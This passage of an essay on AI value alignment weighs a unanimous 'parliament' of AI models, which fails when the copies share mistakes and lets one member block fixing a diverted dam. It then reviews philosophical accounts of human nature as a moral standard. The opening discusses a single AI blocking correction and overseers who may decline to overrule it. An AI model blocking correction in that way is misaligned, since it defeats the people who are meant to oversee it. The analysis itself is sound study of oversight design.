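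How much this helps depends on how different the members are. Suppose each would wrongly accept the argument one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three make the same mistake one time in a thousand. But copies of one model share much, and if one such argument in fifty fools all three, the parliament fails at least twenty times as often as it would if their mistakes were independent. Dale and Saad suggest using different designs and training data as well, and say that only experiments can show how well the approach works.

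They also admit that it suits only situations in which doing nothing is fairly safe, unlike driving on a motorway. A related problem arises when values are already wrong. If the dam is already diverting Lowton's water and the parliament needs unanimity to change anything, a single member who favours Upton can keep Lowton's wells dry. People could overrule the parliament, but the people in charge of this dam live in Upton and may not want to.

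### Human nature as a standard

Some philosophers reject Machery's claim that human nature isn't normative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces their view to Aristotle, who argued that a good human being is one who uses reason well, because using reason is the characteristic function of human beings. In the same way, a good eye is one that sees well, because seeing is what eyes are for. Philippa Foot and Rosalind Hursthouse defend modern versions, in which calling someone morally good is the same kind of evaluation as calling a plant or an animal a flourishing member of its species.

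Michael Thompson explains how such a standard can differ from what is typical. "The domestic cat has four legs" remains true although some cats have three, and he thinks such a statement can be true even if the trait is rare. A true description of how human beings live might therefore fit only a few of them. Outgroup bias could then be a defect even though it is common, and no one could learn that from Machery's list.

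Thompson also denies that we discover the human form of life by observing people. In his view, we already presuppose it when we think of ourselves as breathing, eating or feeling pain. Because his view starts from how we understand ourselves as humans, it is partly protected from Hull's point that evolution singles out no normal human form. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia raises the worry that Thompson is only describing folk biology, and the fact that people tend to ascribe essences to species doesn't show that species have them.

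James Lenman's objection is harder to answer. He doubts that judging something as a specimen of its kind has the authority we expect of morality. Suppose an expert proved that flourishing humans share water with strangers. A man could accept the proof and say that he doesn't mind being a poor specimen.

The standard might not even favour Lowton. According to Hursthouse, social animals flourish when they are well equipped to survive, continue the species, enjoy their characteristic pleasures without pain, and contribute to their group. Reason changes how humans pursue these ends, but humans must still serve them. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that impersonal benevolence is therefore unlikely to be a virtue on her account. Nell, the islander who wanted to be alone, might well fall short of the standard too.

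John McDowell and Martha Nussbaum avoid Lenman's objection by treating human nature as an ethical idea from the start. For Nussbaum, we decide which features belong to human nature by reflecting on what matters in a human life. The result has authority for us because it is what we have concluded we should value. But the Stanford Encyclopedia asks what the concept of human nature then adds, and it is hard to see a good answer. A designer could ask people for their considered ethical views without mentioning human nature.

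A machine could learn some of this. It could study Hursthouse's four ends much as a vet studies what keeps a horse healthy. It couldn't start where Thompson does, because it doesn't breathe or eat, but it could learn from people who do, as a language model learns the word "cruel" from people who use it. Its target would then be what those people would say after careful thought. For McDowell's and Nussbaum's versions, it would have to reflect on new ethical cases as humans would, which is what Carlsmith means by human-like philosophy.

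Some philosophers in the tradition of Kant hold that what matters about us is our ability to act for reasons. On the most radical form of this view, we belong to the kind "person", which could also include "synthetically created agents". A machine of that kind might understand from its own experience what it is to act for a reason, as well as we do, but it would still have to ask the people of Lowton what they needed the water for.

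### What each response has to add

All four responses to the original argument therefore need a premise about what ought to be done. A designer who targets evolved values must also argue that an AI system should serve preferences because they are common and evolved, and then explain why outgroup bias is an exception. RogerDearnaley would probably appeal to reflection, but then reflection rather than evolution would rule out the bias.

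Someone who relies on an unanalysed concept of human nature has to add that people's considered judgements about it should guide the system, and has to say whose judgements those are. If the judgements come only from Upton's residents, they may decide that "our values" means Upton's values.

On the third response, the system learns what each person wants, and the missing premise is that a want deserves some weight simply because somebody has it. This is the most plausible of the four additions, and once the designer applies it to everyone, what people in Lowton want also counts. But it needs a limit because some people in Upton might want the village to suffer, and a system that has learned this wish accurately shouldn't help fulfil it.

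People who think there are no human values to learn also have to argue that agreements deserve respect, and say who should be a party to them. For example, if only Upton's residents vote on the dam, they can agree unanimously to fill their pools.
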